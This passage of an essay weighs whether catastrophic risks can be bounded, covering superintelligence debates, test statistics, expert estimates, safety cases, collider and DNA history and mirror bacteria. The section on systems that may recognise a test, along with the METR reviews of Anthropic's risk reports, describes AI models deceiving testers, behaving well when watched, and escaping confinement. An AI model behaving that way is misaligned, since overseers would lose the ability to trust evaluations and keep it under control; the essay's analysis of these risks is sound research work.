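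Tegmark agreed that learning from mistakes had worked for cars and fire, but argued that it stops working once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many. He said this is why nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb. When Ball said companies would be liable for any harm, Tegmark asked whom they would pay if everyone was dead. Ball conceded that liability can't deal with disasters larger than a company's assets, and that such disasters are a classic case for other public policy.

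After that concession, the disagreement was mostly about how likely the disaster is. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, and said he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would happen. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments don't regulate. Neither figure is a bound. Ball said he couldn't prove a negative, so he in effect accepts premise 2 and rejects premise 3. Anyone who dismisses Tegmark's estimate because it is a guess should not rely on Ball's either.

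### Banning what nobody can define

Ball first objected in the debate that a law against superintelligence would have to define it. He imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics and was better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected one by about 2030 and didn't think it would be inherently dangerous, but a ban would cover it under many definitions of superintelligence. Kaplan goes further and says people can't ban something that doesn't exist, especially when no test can distinguish it from present systems or identify the research that leads to it.

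Governments can ban a technology that does not yet exist. Many countries outlawed human reproductive cloning although nobody had cloned a person. But those laws could describe a specific procedure, which is harder to do for superintelligence.

Tegmark would leave the word out of the law. Legislators would list the harms they won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and a company would have to show independent experts that its system was unlikely enough to cause them. He compares this to nuclear power, where he says a company must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years before it can start building. Ball replied that aircraft regulators ask for something more manageable. They require evidence that the turbine blades and other parts meet specific technical standards, not proof that the plane won't crash. Nobody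 yet knows what the equivalent standards would be for a system that can do almost anything.

Tegmark's proposal also differs from the *Statement on Superintelligence* that he was defending. Drug companies may make and test a medicine before they apply to sell it, whereas the *Statement* would prohibit development itself. If a superintelligent system could escape during testing, approval before release would come too late. If it couldn't escape, Ball has a good point that researchers must build at least large parts of a system to find out whether it is safe.

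Another way to avoid defining superintelligence is to limit the number of operations used in training, as the MIRI draft agreement does. Inspectors can measure that number, but the limit would also stop many systems that are nowhere near superintelligent, as Ball feared. So a government can write an enforceable ban without the definition if it is willing to prohibit a good deal of harmless work. The ban would prohibit the same work whether the government acts because nobody has proved safety or because its own estimate of the risk has passed a threshold.

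## Whether a catastrophic risk can be bounded, and by what evidence

Premise 2 holds that nobody can show the probability of catastrophe to be below *t*. To judge that claim, one has to know what evidence would establish such a bound. People can try to bound a risk with trials, the historical record, theoretical arguments or expert estimates. All of these work worst when the feared event is both very rare and new.

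### Trials without a failure

Suppose an engineer opens and closes a safety valve *n* times and it never sticks. If it sticks with probability *p* each time, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence she can reject any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. Setting

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Three hundred clean trials therefore bound the failure rate at about 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million.

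Trials can bound a risk only if they are independent and representative of real use. Opening a valve three million times in a warm workshop, for example, gives no upper limit on how often it will stick in frost.

Testing alone cannot show that aircraft software meets its safety target, because it would take far more trials than anyone can run. Regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a target that Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites as a model of strictness. Supporting that figure would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would need 34 years, and engineers would have to start again if they changed the program.

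In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued for this reason that testing cannot establish such reliability. They also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program that check one another. If three versions each failed in one hour out of 1,000, and their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as showing the required reliability directly.

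Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. A person who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. To be confident about a billion hours, she would need strong reasons for confidence before the tests began.

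Three hundred trials would be enough to establish a modest bound, such as a *t* of 1%. For superintelligence, the main obstacle is not the number of trials but that a failed trial would be the catastrophe itself, and a successful one would change the world in which the second trial took place. Developers can test weaker or confined systems instead, but they then have to argue that these represent the system people fear. The firm with the soil bacterium has the same difficulty, since its greenhouse trials bound the risk only where there are no wild relatives.

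### What survival shows

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If each year counts as a trial, the 3/*n* rule puts the annual probability of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000, or 0.15% a century. This bound covers every natural cause, including ones nobody has thought of.

It doesn't cover anything people have invented since. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the same rule only shows that their annual probability of ending civilisation is below about 3.7%. For superintelligence *n* is zero, so the rule gives no bound.

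Even for natural risks, survivors can only observe survival. If a thousand inhabited planets each had a 90% chance of being destroyed before now, about a hundred would remain, and the inhabitants of each would find an unbroken record of survival. The inhabitants of a thousand very safe planets would find the same record. An unbroken record may therefore be no evidence about which group the survivors belong to.

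Some philosophers think this goes too far. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen fire at him can reasonably infer that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed the alternative. This dispute about how to reason from one's own existence is unresolved.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using evidence that could have differed even among survivors. Craters on the moon show how often large asteroids pass nearby, and the impacts that made them left observers on earth unharmed. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the age of the earth in a similar way. If disasters that sterilise whole planets were common, most observers would live early in cosmic history, on planets that formed before the earth. Since the earth formed fairly late, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. Their method can bound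 the risk from natural events and from experiments that only repeat what nature already does, but not from a technology with no natural counterpart.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Without trials or relevant history, a scientist may still be able to argue from theory that a disaster is nearly impossible, but the argument may contain a mistake. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the risk researcher Anders Sandberg worked out the implications of this possibility in *Probing the Improbable* (2008).

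Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*).

An expert who calculates a probability of one in a billion has supplied only P(*X*|*A*), the probability if her argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it isn't, and that without the argument a reasonable person would put the risk at 1 in 1,000. Then

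P(*X*) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10^−6.

So an expert whose argument yields a risk of one in a billion can justify an estimate of only about one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument, so refining the calculation doesn't help. If the expert had derived one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total probability |
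|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

Published error rates give a rough idea of the first column. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the point to particle colliders, cites a finding that as many as 1 in 100 life-science articles may contain errors serious enough for retraction. It cites another that 1 in 10 articles in two elite journals had flawed statistics. Many of those errors probably didn't change the conclusions, and a safety review by several teams should be more reliable than an ordinary article. Even so, a claim that an argument has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong needs some defence.

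The second column, the probability of disaster if the argument fails, is harder to fill in because the argument was often the only basis anyone had for judging the risk. The regulator who tried to complete the toxicologist's sum had the same difficulty.

One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel. They also turn the formula on themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In the example above, the probability would then be

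0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6 ≈ 10^−7,

which is still a hundred times the expert's figure.

Scientists can make a mistake less likely by deriving testable predictions or by finding a second, independent argument. If each of two arguments has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk then falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But two arguments from the same research community may share an assumption. If one flaw in ten would ruin both arguments, the total risk is about one in ten million.

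The formula also applies to evidence from trials and history, where *A* is the claim that the trials were representative or that the future will resemble the past. Three million trials without a failure don't support a bound of one in a million if there is a 1% chance that they tested the wrong conditions.

### What experts estimate

For advanced AI, most of the published figures are personal estimates. In a survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, now three years old (2023), the median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10% for the chance that an *inability to control* AI would have that result. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the doubled figure still suggests that the respondents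 had no settled figure in mind.

Discussion doesn't seem to bring the estimates together. After its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend weeks examining one another's reasons. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. *Why They Disagree* analysed 209 conclusions about existential risk that guests had drawn on one podcast, and compared optimistic ones with pessimistic ones from different speakers. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The speakers rarely disputed present facts, and mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, which present evidence settles least well.

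*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on the probabilities Ord published in a later book, suggests that for most existential risks other than asteroid impacts, experts may remain uncertain by orders of magnitude even after much more research. If an estimate is as high as 10%, it could be a hundred times too high but at most ten times too low, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

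In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne try to make the estimates more disciplined by dividing the question. They list four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems turn out to have goals compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, gives the chance of destruction. The time frame is a few thousand years, and "destroyed" includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy.

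The table gives five of their sample reasoners. Its last column shows the risk without a ban, because a government needs to know that when deciding whether to impose one.

| Reasoner | Barriers | Ban | Good goals | Oversight | Probability of destruction | Without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
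| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The optimist thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and gets a probability of destruction 6,561 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues accept that reasonable disagreements can compound like this, but argue that the strong optimist is overconfident and that the risk is at least 5%. To keep the risk from exceeding 5%, someone who thinks the first two safeguards together have an 80% chance of preventing powerful AI must give the other two together at least a 75% chance of preventing destruction if it is built.

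That is a good challenge to anyone who feels sure of survival for no particular reason. But it depends on rejecting the strong optimist's figures, and someone who expects scientific barriers to hold for thousands of years can still give a very low figure.

The method is more useful for working out what a bound would require. Without a ban, three safeguards remain. To show that the risk is below 1%, one would have to justify about 78% confidence that each would work, given that the earlier ones had failed. A bound of one in a million would require 99% confidence in each. Nobody has evidence about how powerful AI would behave that could justify such confidence, so the exercise does not refute premise 2 for superintelligence at any of the usual thresholds.

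### Systems that may recognise a test

Existing AI systems are easier to assess because developers can test them, and they do so extensively before release. But Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can bound the failure rate of a general-purpose system, since the possible inputs are effectively unlimited and nobody knows what share of them the tests cover. Häggström notes that people kept discovering new abilities in earlier models for many months after release.

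Unlike a valve, an AI system might be able to tell whether an engineer is watching. Häggström calls testing circular for this reason. The results can be trusted only if the system has neither the ability nor the inclination to deceive its testers, which is part of what the tests were supposed to find out.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would misbehave in 1% of tests. The developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. A dangerous model would have had only a 0.004% chance of passing them all, so the probability that this one is dangerous falls to about 1 in 200,000. Now suppose that one dangerous model in five can recognise a test and behaves well throughout. The probability after the same 1,000 passes is

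(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 2.2%,

and a million more tests would leave it there. To reduce it, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as a way to read the model's intentions from its internal workings.

### Safety cases and METR's reviews

Engineers who can't rely on tests alone combine them with other evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators introduced the practice for nuclear power in 1965, and several AI developers have since adopted it. A safety case could in principle bound a risk, because it can include reasons to think the tests are representative and an analysis of what would happen if they weren't.

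In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In aviation, a safety case follows a design from the first drawings until the aircraft is retired. Engineers argue that a plane is safe because of the decisions they made at every stage, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly write the argument once the system is finished, which amounts to saying that they looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision the company has already made. They see a similar worry in the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that having to argue for safety distorts developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence.

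Other critics doubt that the people who sign a safety case still understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes two causes: the pressure to release quickly, and the growing use of AI to draft the documents, which can look coherent when nobody has thought the argument through. Outside checks are also rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its central claim. (The 3/*n* rule puts the true share below about 30%, so ten papers are enough to show that the practice isn't common.)

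Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments about the danger from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

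The full *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they get larger. None of this is a bound in the sense of premise 2, because one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another might take it to mean 10%.

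That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the argument "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

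The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's position is much like the microbiologist's. The reviewers thought a catastrophe was unlikely but could not demonstrate it. Their main reason, the model's limited ability, will also stop applying once a more capable model arrives.

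METR has reached similar verdicts on another danger, that AI systems will take over research and speed up their own development. Earlier in 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. The reviewers had much more access to private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Better access made the reviewers more confident, but their conclusion about the risk was still a judgement.

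### Proofs about software

A mathematical proof doesn't depend on sampling, so the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to it. Until recently, proving properties of even a small program took experts years. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). A computer checks every step of these proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

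According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries and guarantee that none will crash, misuse memory or fail an internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are too many such inputs to test them all, so for this narrow question a proof achieves what Butler and Finelli said testing could not.

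But the guarantee holds for a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, and real machines can depart from the model. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, another part of the online supplement to their book. In theory, a program that has no permission to write to a memory cell cannot change it, but in a real chip it can rapidly rewrite the cells on either side until electrical interference flips the one in the middle. Attackers have used this technique, known as rowhammer, against computers whose software contained no relevant error.

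In terms of Ord's formula, a proof can reduce P(*X*|*A*) to zero, but *A* then includes the claims that the hardware matches the model and that the proved property is the one that matters. Nobody has written a precise definition of "never causes a catastrophe", as people have for "never misuses memory". Unlike an ordinary program, a trained AI system also gets its behaviour from billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually.

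Proofs could still help bound part of the danger. If developers proved that the software confining an AI system had no exploitable flaw, they would rule out one route of escape and could concentrate on the others, such as the hardware and the people who talk to the system.

### Not bounded yet, or impossible to bound

The statement that no one can bound a catastrophic risk may mean that no one can do so with present knowledge or that no one ever will. For superintelligence, the evidence so far supports the first claim. Showing that no one ever will requires an argument about every method that people might still discover.

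In the reconstruction of his reasoning in *Why They Disagree*, Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The system would keep learning and modifying itself, so a proof about one version might not apply to the next. It could also store parts of its code elsewhere, and a proof about the original program wouldn't cover those parts.

This, like his point about bug-free software, counts more against a permanent guarantee than against a bound. A developer might also build a system that can't modify itself, or that can do so only in ways that preserve the property in question.

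Some impossibility arguments appeal to a theorem from the 1950s, which implies that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do some particular thing. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Programmers can prove things about a program they wrote with proof in mind, and Claude's 239 proofs show that this is sometimes possible even for programs that weren't designed for it.

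The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects Yampolskiy's picture for a different reason. He expects developers to improve AI gradually and correct failures as they appear. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that no single system gains a lasting advantage, and people's own AI assistants to block manipulative systems much as spam filters block unwanted mail. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. If LeCun is right, developers could accumulate the trials needed to bound the risk. His forecast is a reason to expect a bound later, but it doesn't provide one now, because he hasn't shown that failures will stay recoverable.

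Cappelen and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Yampolskiy's without requiring perfection. They accept that AI may help make AI safer, but expect danger to outpace safety at times as new abilities appear. If one dangerous period in each decade carried a 0.1% chance of destruction, the total risk over a thousand years would be about 9.5%. As with the repeated exposures Taleb and colleagues describe, the total stays low if the danger shrinks fast enough from one period to the next. Nobody knows whether it will, so a long-term bound is hard to obtain, though the argument doesn't show that it is impossible.

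A regulator could ask for less, such as a bound on the risk over the next five years that the developer must then renew. That would suit a system people can switch off, but it would be of little use for one they can't, because releasing that system also exposes people to its risks after the five years end.

Most people who campaign against superintelligence don't think it is impossible to bound the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think a literal proof of safety is probably impossible, but they don't ask for one, and they say they approve of "society taking justified risks". MIRI's conditions for lifting its proposed halt make sense only if researchers could one day know enough to meet them.

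## What a bound, or the lack of one, changed in earlier decisions

Scientists have several times had to decide whether to continue work that some of their colleagues feared. Physicists faced the question before the first atomic test and before switching on two particle colliders. Biologists faced it when they learned to join DNA from different species, and they face it now over bacteria made of mirror-image molecules. In each case somebody asked for a bound, or something like one, but the answers varied widely, and so did their effect on what people did.

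### The first atomic test

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to fuse its nitrogen too, the reaction would spread around the world.

Very hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation that escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger, assuming for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but by a factor of only about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees,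 which they found disquieting.

They also argued that heating enough air to that temperature would take more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear explosive. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, they added, the radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), considers this a fairly definitive refutation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were a little more guarded. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had modelled, and said further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and satisfactory experiments were lacking. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates their report to 1946, after the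 test in July 1945, so the people who decided to go ahead were relying on earlier calculations that only members of a secret project could check.

None of the three physicists gave a probability, so it is unclear where the most famous number in the story came from. In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

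Compton apparently never corrected the interview, and Kent infers that he did say it, and that he thought a real risk of about three in a million was the most anyone should accept. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that comes to

0.000003 × 2.3 billion ≈ 7,000 expected deaths.

If Bethe's account is right, the physicists went ahead because they thought the reaction was impossible, so nobody needed to decide how small a chance was small enough. They were denying the claim, in the argument for prohibition, that the test *might* cause a catastrophe. Their argument could still have contained a mistake, and the chance of that is the dominant term in Ord's formula.

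Bomb designers did make large mistakes. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. An error of that size would have exceeded the factor of 1.6 but made almost no difference to the gap between six kilograms and a thousand tonnes. So the second argument probably gave more assurance that the test was safe than any refinement of the first could have.

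### Brookhaven and the Moon

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, some people worried that it would make a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek was trying to calm this fear when he seems to have set off a larger one. He mentioned a different possibility, the strangelet, and the press took it up even though he called a disaster of that kind "not plausible".

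A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains particles called strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a description of the result as an object with about the mass of the earth and a radius of about 100 metres. The charge matters because a positive strangelet would repel ordinary nuclei.

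Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. They included Wilczek and Wit Busza, who led one of the collider's experiments. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" the disaster and that there was no reason to delay.

They also argued from the Moon's survival. Heavy nuclei from space have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and if such collisions could produce a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago. A group at CERN used the stars to calculate a separate bound on the risk. If strangelets were destroying stars, astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do.

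Kent multiplied these bounds by the six billion people then alive. The Moon figures here are the reviewers' revised ones.

| Evidence | Bound for ten years of running | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, rapid destruction of the earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
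| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In their first version, the Brookhaven reviewers had Moon bounds ten times weaker than these, the worst being about 1 in 10,000, and described even that as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each, and if the risk per run were as high as their bound allowed, the chance of destroying the earth at some point would be

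1 − (1 − 2 × 10^−8)^50,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Kent tests a bound by asking what people would do if they knew the risk was exactly that high. He thinks nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, so a bound that allows 120 expected deaths isn't reassuring enough on its own. He also cites British policy on nuclear waste, which sets a limit of one in a million a year on the risk of killing about five people. Applying that limit consistently to the whole population would require a risk of catastrophe far below 10^−15 a year.

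Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. That seems a poor reply. Kent wasn't predicting 120 deaths, and he stressed that a bound is not an estimate and that the true risk may well be zero. A better objection is that he counts the possible losses and leaves out the benefits of the research. He grants part of this, but points out that the laboratory had called the risk negligible, and never argued that it was worth taking for the sake of the physics. (Posner later tried that calculation for this same collider.)

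After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the reassuring descriptions and said they wouldn't try to decide what probability was acceptable. They still thought the theory was enough by itself. As Kent understood it, the American government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version of the review, and as far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for approval again. The collider started in 2000. The approval stayed in place even though the reviewers no longer claimed that the bound was low enough.

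The Moon argument also had a weakness in its physics. A nucleus from space hits a stationary Moon, so anything it creates shoots into the rock at great speed and may break up, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave a strangelet almost at rest. The evidence from nature was supposed to protect people against mistakes in the theory, but to apply it to colliding beams, the reviewers had to rely on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form, move and survive.

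### The Large Hadron Collider and dense stars

Physicists had a better answer to the problem of speed by 2008, when CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider. The fear this time was that the collider would create a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the earth and swallow it.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) begins with the conditions the danger would require. For the collider to make black holes at all, gravity would have to become strong at much lower energies than most physicists expect. The black holes would also have to last, although theory predicts that they evaporate almost at once. Whatever stopped them from evaporating would still have to let them shed their electric charge.

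If all of that is true, particles from space would make the same black holes whenever they struck a star or a planet. A fast, uncharged black hole might pass straight through the earth, so the earth's survival is weak evidence that they are harmless. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop one. In every scenario where a black hole would swallow the earth quickly enough to matter, it would swallow a white dwarf much sooner, and astronomers can see white dwarfs that are billions of years old. *Black Holes at the LHC* (2008) argues that these stars are in at least as much danger as the earth and have survived.

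This argument gives no probability, but it is more convincing than the Brookhaven figures. The earth is in danger only if several unlikely theories are true and the stars have also survived for some reason nobody has thought of. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who made the argument, worked at CERN and helped write its official safety report, which a committee of outside physicists then endorsed.

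The safety argument from natural collisions applies only to collisions that nature has already matched, so each more powerful machine needs a new analysis. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) analyzed a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. They ruled out stable black holes that carry a charge.

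### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Researchers had just learned to join genes from different species and put them into bacteria. Berg had planned to use a virus that causes tumours in rodents, and some scientists feared that bacteria carrying its genes might spread cancer from person to person. Others worried about infections that no antibiotic could treat. The feared harm was milder than in the other cases, since few people expected the end of civilisation.

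Nobody had a bound on the risk, and by the letter's own account the concern rested on judgement because there were hardly any data. Biologists seem to have complied anyway.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended that a few kinds of experiment wait and that most of the work restart under precautions matched to its estimated danger, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The general pause therefore ended after seven months, although nobody had yet put a bound on the risk.

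The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976, but the guidelines applied only to researchers it paid for. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier work at Harvard and MIT until a panel of ordinary residents had studied it. The panel approved the work early the next year, with some extra conditions.

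The evidence came afterwards. Specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and agreed that inserting DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of bacteria into an epidemic microbe. Two scientists at the National Institutes of Health, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, organised experiments designed to make harm likely if the danger was real. Their team put the genes of a virus that readily infects mice into bacteria, then exposed mice to the bacteria inside a high-security building. In most versions of the experiment the mice stayed healthy, and in the rest infection was far harder to produce than with the ordinary virus.

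A worst-case experiment can justify a bound without thousands of trials. If the combination most likely to do harm does almost none, people can worry less about the others. This reasoning works only if the experiment tested the worst case, and critics objected that one virus in one strain of bacteria couldn't represent every combination somebody might make.

The National Institutes of Health began to relax its guidelines in January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. The worst-case experiments weren't the only reason, since their full results appeared in print about two months after the relaxation began. Laboratories had also worked for several years without an outbreak. Some biologists argued that gut bacteria are exposed to DNA from dead cells all the time, so many such combinations had probably already occurred in nature. There was also much more to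 lose from strict rules after researchers showed in 1978 that bacteria could make human insulin.

Biologists could collect this evidence because a failed test would have meant some sick mice in a sealed building.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed ingredients and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, and by most estimates no one will be able to make one for another ten to thirty years.

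In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems, and many of the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, recognise them largely by the shape of their molecules. Mirror bacteria might escape both, cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species. The 38 signatories included researchers who had hoped to create such bacteria one day, and most of the group had started out sceptical of the danger.

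Their rule is very close to premise 3, except that it requires compelling evidence rather than a number. They wrote that nobody should create mirror life, even with built-in safeguards, unless "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers." They would not restrict most research on mirror *molecules*, because it may lead to useful medicines.

They also argue that mirror bacteria would bring few benefits, since chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. This makes the ban much easier to defend. Suppose mirror bacteria were worth $1 billion more than the alternatives, and count human extinction as a loss of $80 quadrillion, as Jones's $10 million per life implies. The ban would then break even if the chance of mirror bacteria causing extinction were about 1 in 80 million. Someone who cares only about expected value, not about who bears the burden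 of proof, would support the ban unless she thought the risk was smaller than that.

Nobody has a bound anywhere near that low, or even a good estimate. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse accept that the danger is uncertain but would rather nobody tested it by experiment. Unlike with the colliders, there is no reassuring evidence from nature. Adamala and colleagues explain that evolution moves in small steps and could never reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Mirror bacteria have therefore never had the chance to compete, and their absence doesn't show that they would do badly.

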